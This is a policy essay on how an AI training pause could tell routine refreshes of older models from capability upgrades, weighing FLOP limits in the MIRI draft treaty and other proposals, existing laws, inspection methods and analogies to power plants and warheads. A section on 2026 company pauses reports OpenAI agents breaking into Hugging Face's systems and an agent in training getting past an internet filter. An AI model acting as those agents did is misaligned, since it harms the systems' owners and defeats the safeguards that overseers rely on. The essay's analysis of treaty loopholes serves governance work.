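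Newer models get much more post-training. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trains its own coding models. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the model's post-training used more computing than the pre-training of its base model. For a later model, Composer 2.5, Cursor says that 85% of the computing went into additional training and reinforcement learning on top of an open model. If the base had taken as much computing as DeepSeek-V3, the other 85% would come to 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 190 times the limit. A developer could not repeat post-training on that scale during a pause, so it would have to refresh the finished model, the method with the least evidence about what happens to safety training.

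### What post-training has added to capability

The same 10²³ FLOP could also be used to improve a model's abilities. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues reviewed improvements that developers had made to finished models, such as teaching them to use tools. Most raised benchmark scores by as much as a fivefold increase in training computing would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

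That was before reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a hard problem, software scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* found that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, did far better than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics, without using much more computing power for training. According to *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI used the GPT-4o base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so 18 months of gains came from post-training alone.

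The formula needs a small change for reinforcement learning, because the model first has to write the text it learns from. Writing takes two operations per active parameter per token and learning takes six, for a total of eight. Epoch AI reports an estimate that DeepSeek generated about 2 trillion tokens to turn DeepSeek-V3 into the reasoning model R1. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, so the run took 8 × 37 billion × 2 trillion = 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's figure of about 6 × 10²³. Adding V3's pre-training gives a total that agrees with Scher and colleagues' figure for R1, about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

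DeepSeek's own figure implies a smaller run. The company used 100,000 H800 hours to train R1-Zero, a version that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. At the efficiency of V3's pre-training, that would be 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. But reinforcement learning usually keeps chips less busy. Denain and Wu assume it runs at 5% to 20% of peak speed, which would put the run between 0.3 and 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The training that gave an ordinary chatbot roughly the abilities of o1 may therefore have fitted under the proposed limit.

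| Training run | Estimated FLOP | Multiple of 10²³ |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft), reinforcement learning | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.0004 |
| DeepSeek-V3, all post-training | 6 × 10²¹ | 0.06 |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia), reinforcement learning | 1 to 1.5 × 10²³ | 1 to 1.5 |
| DeepSeek R1-Zero, from chip hours | 0.3 to 1.2 × 10²³ | 0.3 to 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, from tokens generated | 6 × 10²³ | 6 |
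| Composer 2.5, if its base cost as much as DeepSeek-V3 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 190 |

Before the reinforcement learning, Phi-4 and Nemotron were both fine-tuned on worked solutions written by other companies' reasoning models. The table's figures for them leave out the computing behind those solutions. Epoch AI concludes that good benchmark scores are a poor guide to how much reinforcement learning a model has had.

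Mistral Large 4 is a more recent case. Mistral published a preview on 6 October 2026 and then continued reinforcement learning for three weeks. Lautier reports that the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of working through a command line, rose from 28% to 41%. Mistral trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, each with a peak of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. If all of them had worked on reinforcement learning at 5% to 20% of that peak, they would have reached 10²³ FLOP in 15 hours to two and a half days, and three weeks would have used 9 to 34 times that amount. Mistral may have used only part of the cluster. If it used a tenth or less, the 13-point gain could have come from a run near the limit.

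### Telling a refresh from an upgrade

A run of 0.9 × 10²³ FLOP on a model like DeepSeek-V3 could be used to update it with a year of new public code or to turn it into something close to R1-Zero. An inspector couldn't tell which from the FLOP count, because the two runs are nearly the same size.

The training data helps distinguish a code refresh from reinforcement learning, because a refresh uses files, while reinforcement learning requires problems and scoring software. But some refreshes are also the first half of an upgrade. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes how Cursor took the open model Kimi K2.5, continued pre-training it on mostly code, and then ran large-scale reinforcement learning. Cursor found that the better the model became at predicting text in the first phase, the better it did after the second. A company that refreshed its model's knowledge of software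 libraries would be doing much the same as Cursor's first phase. Even if it only wanted to stop its assistant recommending functions that no longer exist, it might end up with a better starting point for later reinforcement learning.

The strongest reason to think 10²³ FLOP is a safe allowance is that reinforcement learning has diminishing returns. Epoch AI notes that scores on mathematics and coding have risen roughly in line with the logarithm of the computing used. If a flagship model has already had 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning, another 10²³ adds 1% to that total, which on that curve produces less than half a percent of the gain from a tenfold increase. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* finds that it takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more computing when it answers. Ord thinks the impressive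 early gains were possible because developers started from a very low base.

Ord's ratio also suggests that a company could make up for a cap on training by using more inference. If 10,000 times more training matches 100 times more inference, then 100 times more training matches about ten times more inference. A company barred from a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning could get a similar gain by letting its frozen model reason ten times longer, at ten times the cost per answer.

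The argument from diminishing returns works best for a model that has already had a lot of reinforcement learning in the relevant skill. Gains should be larger when a company trains an older open-weight model that never had any reasoning training, or trains a strong model on work that nobody has yet built practice problems for. In January 2025, when this kind of reinforcement learning was new, Dario Amodei wrote that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was "enough to get huge gains". A run of 10²³ FLOP falls in that range, since it costs about $160,000 at DeepSeek's pre-training efficiency and perhaps several times that for reinforcement learning.

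Methods and data also affect how much a run achieves, so two companies that each use 10²³ FLOP can end up with models of different ability. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm (2026) studied how to divide a fixed FLOP budget among a larger model, more updates, more attempts at each problem and better scoring. The best model size depended on how the rest of the budget was used, because a larger model uses more computing power per token, which leaves less for attempts and updates.

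Training methods also improve over time. MIRI cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, and says recent data suggests a faster decline. If the threefold decline continued through a pause, a run of 10²³ FLOP in the fifth year would produce a model as capable as one trained with 8.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the first. MIRI proposes banning research into better training methods to prevent this, but even under a complete ban, developers could still use every method known when the ban began, including ones their own company hadn't yet tried.

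Data can replace computing most directly through distillation, in which a weaker model is trained on a stronger model's answers. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's claim that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to do this. If each exchange ran to 5,000 tokens, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 on all of them once would take 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, about a seventh of the limit. During a pause, the stronger model would still be in service, and companies could go on collecting its answers. Distillation would mostly help them catch up with the best existing model, and it is much less clear that it could help anyone surpass it.

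Raising or lowering the limit doesn't separate refresh runs from reinforcement learning runs. Under a limit of 5 × 10²³ FLOP, a developer could refresh a model like DeepSeek-V3 on a year of usable web text, or use the same allowance for most of the reinforcement learning behind R1, even by the higher estimate. A limit of 10²² FLOP would ban both the R1 run and a yearly code refresh, but it would still be 250 times the compute used for Phi-4-reasoning's reinforcement learning. The conflict is worst for the largest models. For a model with 1 trillion active parameters, a refresh on one year of web text takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times what DeepSeek used to pre-train V3.

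## Where rules draw the line between upkeep and new frontier training

A cap on computing power applies equally to a refresh run and an upgrade of the same size, so the people writing a pause's rules need another way to tell them apart. Few have chosen one. Most treaty proposals and laws cover later training of an existing model only in a definition, whose wording can determine whether a yearly refresh is legal.

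### What the MIRI draft allows for older models

Article II of Scher and colleagues' draft treaty treats all later training of older models as post-training, and Article IV sets rules for it by size.

| Further training of an older model | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report and no approval |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Advance report, written approval from US and Chinese inspectors, approved methods only |
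| Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned without an exception |

Developers have to count the operations they perform or the equivalent at 16-bit precision, whichever is higher, so switching to less precise arithmetic doesn't make a run look smaller.

For a run in the middle band, the developer reports all the training code and data and an estimate of the FLOP. Staff of the coalition's technical body get supervised access to the data. On-site inspectors from the United States and China must each approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes. The draft gives inspectors no deadline and names poor access to the data as a ground for refusal without limiting them to that, so one government could hold up updates to the other's models. *Article IV*, a version of the same rules on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It*, is easier on developers on this point because 30 days without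 a reply counts as approval. The agency can extend that period, though, and member states can appeal if the delay becomes excessive.

Under MIRI's draft agreement, training runs above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list. MIRI expects the list to cover methods that existed before the agreement, so that nobody benefits from forbidden research. The draft defines methods broadly, including ways of choosing and generating training data. Replaying old text and restating documents are existing methods, so both could be listed. A better technique invented in the third year of a pause could not be used in these runs until the technical body added it to the list. The draft also restricts research that would dramatically cut the computing needed to develop general-purpose AI, which might include research on teaching a model new facts with a tenth of the text.

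Prompting doesn't count as a method, so operators could keep improving their search tools, instructions and files of notes without permission. But Scher and colleagues want the technical body to watch this work, since a new way of prompting could make an old model perform much better on some critical test.

The technical body's director-general can also grant exceptions, which the United States or China can veto. Scher and colleagues give safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and "other activities deemed safe" as examples. An exception can permit a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit for new models, so presumably it could also permit a large refresh. But the examples don't include keeping a general-purpose chatbot up to date, so a developer would have to argue that it qualifies.

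An exception for upkeep would matter because the penalty for exceeding the limits is severe. The draft treats any unauthorised development beyond them as an attempt to create superintelligence, which could expose a country to sanctions and, as a last resort, to sabotage or military strikes on its data centres. A yearly code refresh of Mistral Large 4 would slightly exceed the limits. The coalition would probably start with a complaint, but lawyers would still keep their company well below the limits.

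As an alternative to refresh runs, the draft also permits developers to train an entirely new model with up to 10²⁴ FLOP, subject to the same approval. That is enough to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 on about 4.5 trillion tokens, 30% as many as DeepSeek-V3 itself was trained on. The new model would be weaker than the best old models but would have information about recent events, and people could use the two together. For example, the new model could flag questions that the old one is likely to answer with outdated information.

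### The reasons behind the limits

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. A developer can estimate FLOP in advance, and inspectors can check the estimate against how many chips run and for how long. MIRI admits that FLOP tracks capability only roughly, and lists the uncertain effect of post-training as one weakness of the measure.

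The 10²³ FLOP limit for older models is a compromise between banning them, which is impossible once their weights are public, and letting people modify them freely. The reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP is about what 16 H100 chips can do in a week, which is too much for a hobbyist to use by accident. Models trained at that scale have so far seemed harmless.

MIRI wants people to have the most advanced AI that doesn't substantially raise the risk of catastrophe, and it accepts that a low limit wastes some of AI's value. It doesn't count outdated knowledge as part of that waste. If it did, it would have to justify the 10²³ FLOP limit by weighing the danger of a larger allowance against the drawbacks of barely updating the biggest models.

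The allowance could also shrink. The director-general can lower the thresholds immediately for 30 days if waiting would be a security risk. The United States and China must then agree to keep the change. If training methods kept improving threefold a year despite the ban on research, and the coalition lowered the limit to hold capability constant, the limit would be 10²³ / 3⁴, or 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, by the fifth year. That is enough to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 on 5.6 billion tokens, roughly a year of arXiv papers with no older data replayed.

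### Successive runs

The limits in Article IV apply to each training run separately, and the draft has no rule for adding successive runs together. The table shows the total further training that three kinds of yearly refresh would involve, using the sizes worked out earlier for a model like DeepSeek-V3 and assuming half of each run uses old text.

| Yearly refresh | Each run | Total after five years | Total after ten years | Ten-year total as a share of original pre-training |
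|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected news and reference pages | 2.2 × 10²² | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2.2 × 10²³ | 7% |
| Scientific papers, restated 10 times | 7.3 × 10²² | 3.7 × 10²³ | 7.3 × 10²³ | 22% |
| Public code | 8.9 × 10²² | 4.4 × 10²³ | 8.9 × 10²³ | 27% |

Every run in the table is legal, and every total is above 10²³ FLOP. A developer that did all three runs each year would have put 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP into the model after ten years, 18 times the limit for a single run. The draft also doesn't require any interval between runs, so a developer that trained on papers on Monday and on code on Thursday could argue that these were two runs.

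Inspectors could refuse a run above 10²² FLOP, since they must approve it and would know the model's history. They have no such control over smaller runs. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could complete about 50 runs a year of just under 10²² FLOP. Over five years that is 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three quarters of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. The cluster's 1,280 gigabytes of memory would make it awkward to train all the weights of a model as large as V3, but a smaller model or an adapter would fit.

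A lifetime limit of 10²³ FLOP would close this gap, but it would also end most upkeep. The news refresh would reach the limit in its fifth year, and a developer could do the code refresh only once. If the lifetime limit were large enough for ten years of refreshes, a developer could use it all at once on reinforcement learning. A yearly allowance for each model, which expires if unused, would avoid both problems. The count would have to follow the weights from one version to the next, so that renaming a model or selling it to another company didn't reset it.

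### Limits in other proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing an international AI agreement. Four focus on verification and do not specify the limits. The other four are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025), *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), and the draft by Scher and colleagues.

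| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | Rule for later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Ban above 10²³ FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence for changes that increase capability |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | None |

The proposed bans' compute thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand, and only Scher and colleagues' draft sets a numerical limit on later training. Under the others, a developer could refresh a model like DeepSeek-V3 on a year of usable web text (4.4 × 10²³ FLOP) without coming near a limit. Refreshing a model with 1 trillion active parameters on the same text would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would break Al Ramiah and colleagues' ban if it applies to later training, and would be regulated under the two most permissive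 proposals.

Miotti and colleagues' licence requirement depends on what a change does to the model, so in principle an update that only adds recent news wouldn't need a licence, while one that makes the model more capable would. However, the developer has to decide whether to apply before training, when it doesn't know how much the model will improve. It could do a small trial run first, but gains from a small run don't always predict those from a large one.

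### Laws that already count modifications

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, including the computing used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's legal duties, as a rule of thumb, if the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. If the company can't find out the original figure, the cutoff is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models.

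For DeepSeek-V3, a third of the original training compute is 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 11 times the MIRI draft's limit for later training. A single yearly refresh would fall far below that third. If the Commission added up the yearly code refreshes, a company would exceed it in the thirteenth year. Under the guidelines, the developer's own later training is part of the original model's life and doesn't create a new model, so the developer's duties continue.

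California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, so repeated updates could eventually push a model over the threshold. A small company that updates somebody else's frontier model doesn't appear to become a frontier developer, because the definition depends on how much computing the company itself used. Frontier developers must also publish a report when they release a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but the law sets no numerical threshold for "substantially modified".

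New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has the same 10²⁶ threshold. The legislature amended it in 2026 to largely match California's law, including how it counts later training. The original bill, passed in 2025, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million.

These laws don't ban training runs. Their thresholds decide which companies have to publish safety plans, assess risks and report incidents, so a badly placed threshold means some paperwork for a company. If a pause used the same thresholds, they would decide whether a model could be updated at all. The European share rule would be a poor fit because it gives the largest allowance to the models with the most original training. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, a third is more than ten times the compute DeepSeek used to pre-train V3.

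### What companies stopped and kept in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each had to draw their own line in 2026. On 18 August, after its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning aimed at deploying its latest models. The pause did not cover pre-training. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

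In September, after an agent in a training run got past an internet filter, OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Newspapers took this to mean that OpenAI had stopped training its latest models, but it could also mean that OpenAI had stopped only work in which models use tools. On that reading, OpenAI could have kept updating a model with plain text, because a model in pre-training only predicts text and cannot act on the outside world.

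OpenAI made the restart depend on additional safeguards and gave no date. It is unclear whether all of the paused work had resumed by December. In late November, thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* listed GPT-6.2 and a newer internal model among the points on a graph OpenAI had just published. So the company was at least testing models newer than GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release it had reportedly shelved in September. It may have pre-trained those newer models before the pause.

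On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next frontier model from November to January. The company also delayed full internal use of a new frontier model and, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public. It will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to build its successors. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, according to UNN.

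In *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Rojas (2026) reports that customers kept access to existing models during the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference to work such as alignment. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay. In early December all of these measures were in force, and Amodei had said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January. ABC News also covered the announcement in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

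Anthropic draws the line between its next model and its current ones. This works over six weeks because nobody needs to refresh a model in that time, but it would become hard to apply over three years. If Anthropic continued pre-training a released Claude model on newer text and gave the result a new version number, it could call this either maintenance or the release of a new frontier model. A company that sets its own rules can decide such cases as it likes, but a treaty partner would want the answer in writing.

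### Six tests and three updates

These rules and proposals use, or could use, six tests, which are based on the FLOP in one run, the FLOP in all runs so far, the update's compute as a share of the original training compute, the training method, the content of the data, and the model's measured abilities after the update. Three updates to a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 show how the tests differ.

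The news refresh is the one in the earlier table. The code refresh trains the model on a year of public code, then uses 5 × 10²² FLOP of reinforcement learning on programming tasks to give it practice with the new libraries. The safeguard update trains the model to refuse a kind of dangerous request that it has been answering, and mixes in ordinary conversations so that it doesn't start refusing harmless requests. The safeguard update here uses 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, as much as DeepSeek used for all of V3's original post-training and probably far more than necessary.

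| Test | News refresh | Code refresh with reinforcement learning | Safeguard update |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per run | 2.2 × 10²² | 1.4 × 10²³, or two runs under 10²³ | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Total FLOP after five years | 1.1 × 10²³ | 6.9 × 10²³ | 3 × 10²² |
| Share of original computing after five years | 3% | 21% | 1% |
| Method | Continued pre-training | Continued pre-training and reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning, perhaps reinforcement learning |
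| Data | News and reference pages | Code, tasks and scoring software | Dangerous requests with refusals, ordinary conversations |
| Ability afterwards | About the same | Probably better at programming | About the same |

The MIRI draft's limit per run gives the right result for the news refresh and the safeguard update. The developer has to report the news refresh, while the safeguard update falls under 10²² FLOP and can start at once, which matters if people are already misusing the model. The draft bans the code refresh if inspectors count it as one run and permits it if they count it as two. The European share test passes all three for years, including the code refresh, the update most likely to make the model more capable.

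A rule based on training method works better for the code refresh. It could allow training on plain text up to a generous yearly limit and set a much lower limit on reinforcement learning. The developer could then teach the model the new libraries but would have to cut back on practice through reinforcement learning, so the assistant would know the functions but perhaps use them less fluently. The MIRI draft's approved list doesn't draw this line, because it separates old methods from new ones, and developers were already using reinforcement learning on a large scale before any agreement.

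A company could get around a limit on reinforcement learning by adding another model's worked solutions, like those used to train Phi-4-reasoning, to the plain text it trains on, so the rule would also need to restrict what that text contains. Inspectors could allow only text that people had published after the model's cutoff, plus restatements of it, and exclude worked solutions written by stronger models. Telling the two apart would get harder during a pause, because people would be publishing a great deal of text written by AI.

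Checking the content of training data could also mislead inspectors about safeguard updates. Safety training uses examples of dangerous requests to teach a model what to refuse, so an inspector searching the data for weapons-related material would find some. The inspector would have to read the answers as well as the requests, and this data would need tighter access controls than a collection of news.

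Comparing the updated model's abilities with the original's comes closest to the purpose of a pause, but the developer learns the result only after training the model. This may be acceptable for a small refresh of a model that inspectors already consider safe, since the developer can delete the new weights and go back to the old ones. It is much less acceptable for a frontier run, which could produce something dangerous at the first attempt.

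I think no single test is good enough, and the most workable rule combines a yearly allowance for training on plain text, a far smaller one for reinforcement learning, and a comparison with the original model before release.

### What inspectors could check

Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared involve on-site inspectors, but only three involve rerunning parts of a declared training run. Reruns are particularly useful for checking a refresh. The developer saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals. An inspector picks an interval at random, loads the copy saved at its start, trains it on the declared data with the declared code, and compares the result with the next saved copy. If the two match apart from small rounding differences, the developer did what it declared in that interval.

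If a developer did something undeclared in a fraction q of a training run's intervals, and inspectors rerun k intervals chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one undeclared interval is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. With q = 5% and k = 60, that is about 95%. If the run has 1,000 intervals, rerunning 60 of them takes about 6% as much computing as the run itself.

The same formula applies to reading the data. If one document in 1,000 is forbidden, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. Inspectors could have a model screen every document and read only the sample themselves. But even a tenth of a percent may be enough to matter. In a run of 100 billion tokens, that is 100 million tokens, or 100,000 worked solutions of 1,000 tokens each.

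Inspectors can check the size of a run by comparing the declared FLOP with how long the chips were busy. The news refresh would take DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips about nine hours, so three days of training on it would need an explanation. Inspectors can also recognise reinforcement learning without reading any data, because the model has to generate attempts between updates, which it doesn't do in continued pre-training.

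All of these checks depend on the developer declaring the run. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that outside observers can find most facilities with 10,000 H100-equivalent chips if nobody is hiding them, mainly by their cooling equipment and power use. A facility with 100 such chips fits in a 12-metre container and looks like any other building with air conditioning. At the speed MIRI assumes, those 100 chips would reach 10²³ FLOP in about 12 days. The limit on older models would therefore be much easier to enforce against large companies, which run declared data centres, than against a small group with a copy of an open-weight model.

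### Perplexity as a capability limit

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare models' capability by perplexity, the measure of prediction error used in several of the experiments on ageing models. Developers would agree not to cross a certain value until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for the logarithm of perplexity on its main evaluation set: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to solve open mathematical problems. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki expects more new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

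Perplexity could fail as a test of refresh runs in both directions, by flagging an ordinary refresh as frontier training or by missing real frontier training. A refreshed model predicts recent text better because it knows the new names and events. Lazaridou and colleagues measured a perplexity gap of 6.3% to 16% between an outdated model and a current one, which is 0.06 to 0.15 on a natural logarithmic scale. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are 0.08 apart on that scale. The comparison is loose, since the older experiment tested very small models on news or scientific text, while OpenAI tested its models on its own code. Still, if inspectors measured perplexity on current text, an ordinary refresh could look like the step from one generation of models to the next.

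They could avoid this by using text from before the original model's cutoff that no developer had trained on. A news refresh should hardly change the score on such text, while an improvement in general prediction would lower it. OpenAI's private code works for now because other companies can't train on it, but a fixed test set has to stay secret for the whole pause.

Perplexity would also fail to measure much of what reinforcement learning does. thezvi objects that it measures only pre-training, noting that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite nearly three years of progress between them. Inspectors relying on perplexity could therefore miss the reinforcement learning half of the code refresh. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning raises capability without lowering perplexity, and that developers' scores are hard to compare because they use different data. The difference in data is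 less of a problem for a refresh, where inspectors compare two versions of the same model on the same text.

### Power plants and warheads

American regulators have faced a similar question about old power plants for decades. The Clean Air Act requires new plants to have modern pollution controls, but older plants need them only after a modification that raises emissions. The Environmental Protection Agency exempted "routine maintenance, repair and replacement" and decided what qualified by weighing the nature, extent, purpose, frequency and cost of the work. Owners complained that they couldn't predict the outcome, while the agency accused several of them of rebuilding old plants and calling it maintenance.

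In 2003 the agency tried a numerical limit instead. An owner could replace parts with equivalent ones if the work cost no more than 20% of the value of replacing the whole unit. The limit applied to each project, so an owner could in theory have replaced nearly everything in five steps. Under a similar limit, a developer could do much the same with successive training runs. A federal court suspended the rule before it took effect and struck it down in 2006, because Congress had written that "any physical change" which increased emissions was a modification. The agency had to go back to judging cases one by one. One lesson for a pause is that a treaty banning "any" increase in capability would leave officials little room to add a practical allowance for upkeep later.

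The United States has maintained its nuclear warheads without a nuclear test since 1992. Engineers replace ageing parts, and a 2010 policy limited them to nuclear components based on previously tested designs and ruled out new military capabilities. Each year the directors of the weapons laboratories assess whether the warheads are still safe and reliable and whether a test is needed. They judge each warhead against its tested design, not just against last year's assessment, so small changes can't add up unnoticed. Evaluators could likewise compare each updated AI model with the original.

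The warhead rules still allowed some improvements. During the life extension of the W76, a submarine-launched warhead, engineers gave it a new fuze. Hans Kristensen, Matthew McKinzie and Theodore Postol argued in 2017 that the fuze made the warhead far better at destroying hardened targets such as missile silos, although its nuclear components kept to the old design. A frozen model can similarly be improved through the search tools, instructions and software around it. The MIRI draft lets developers improve all of these, so a model could become considerably more capable over a ten-year pause without any change to its weights.
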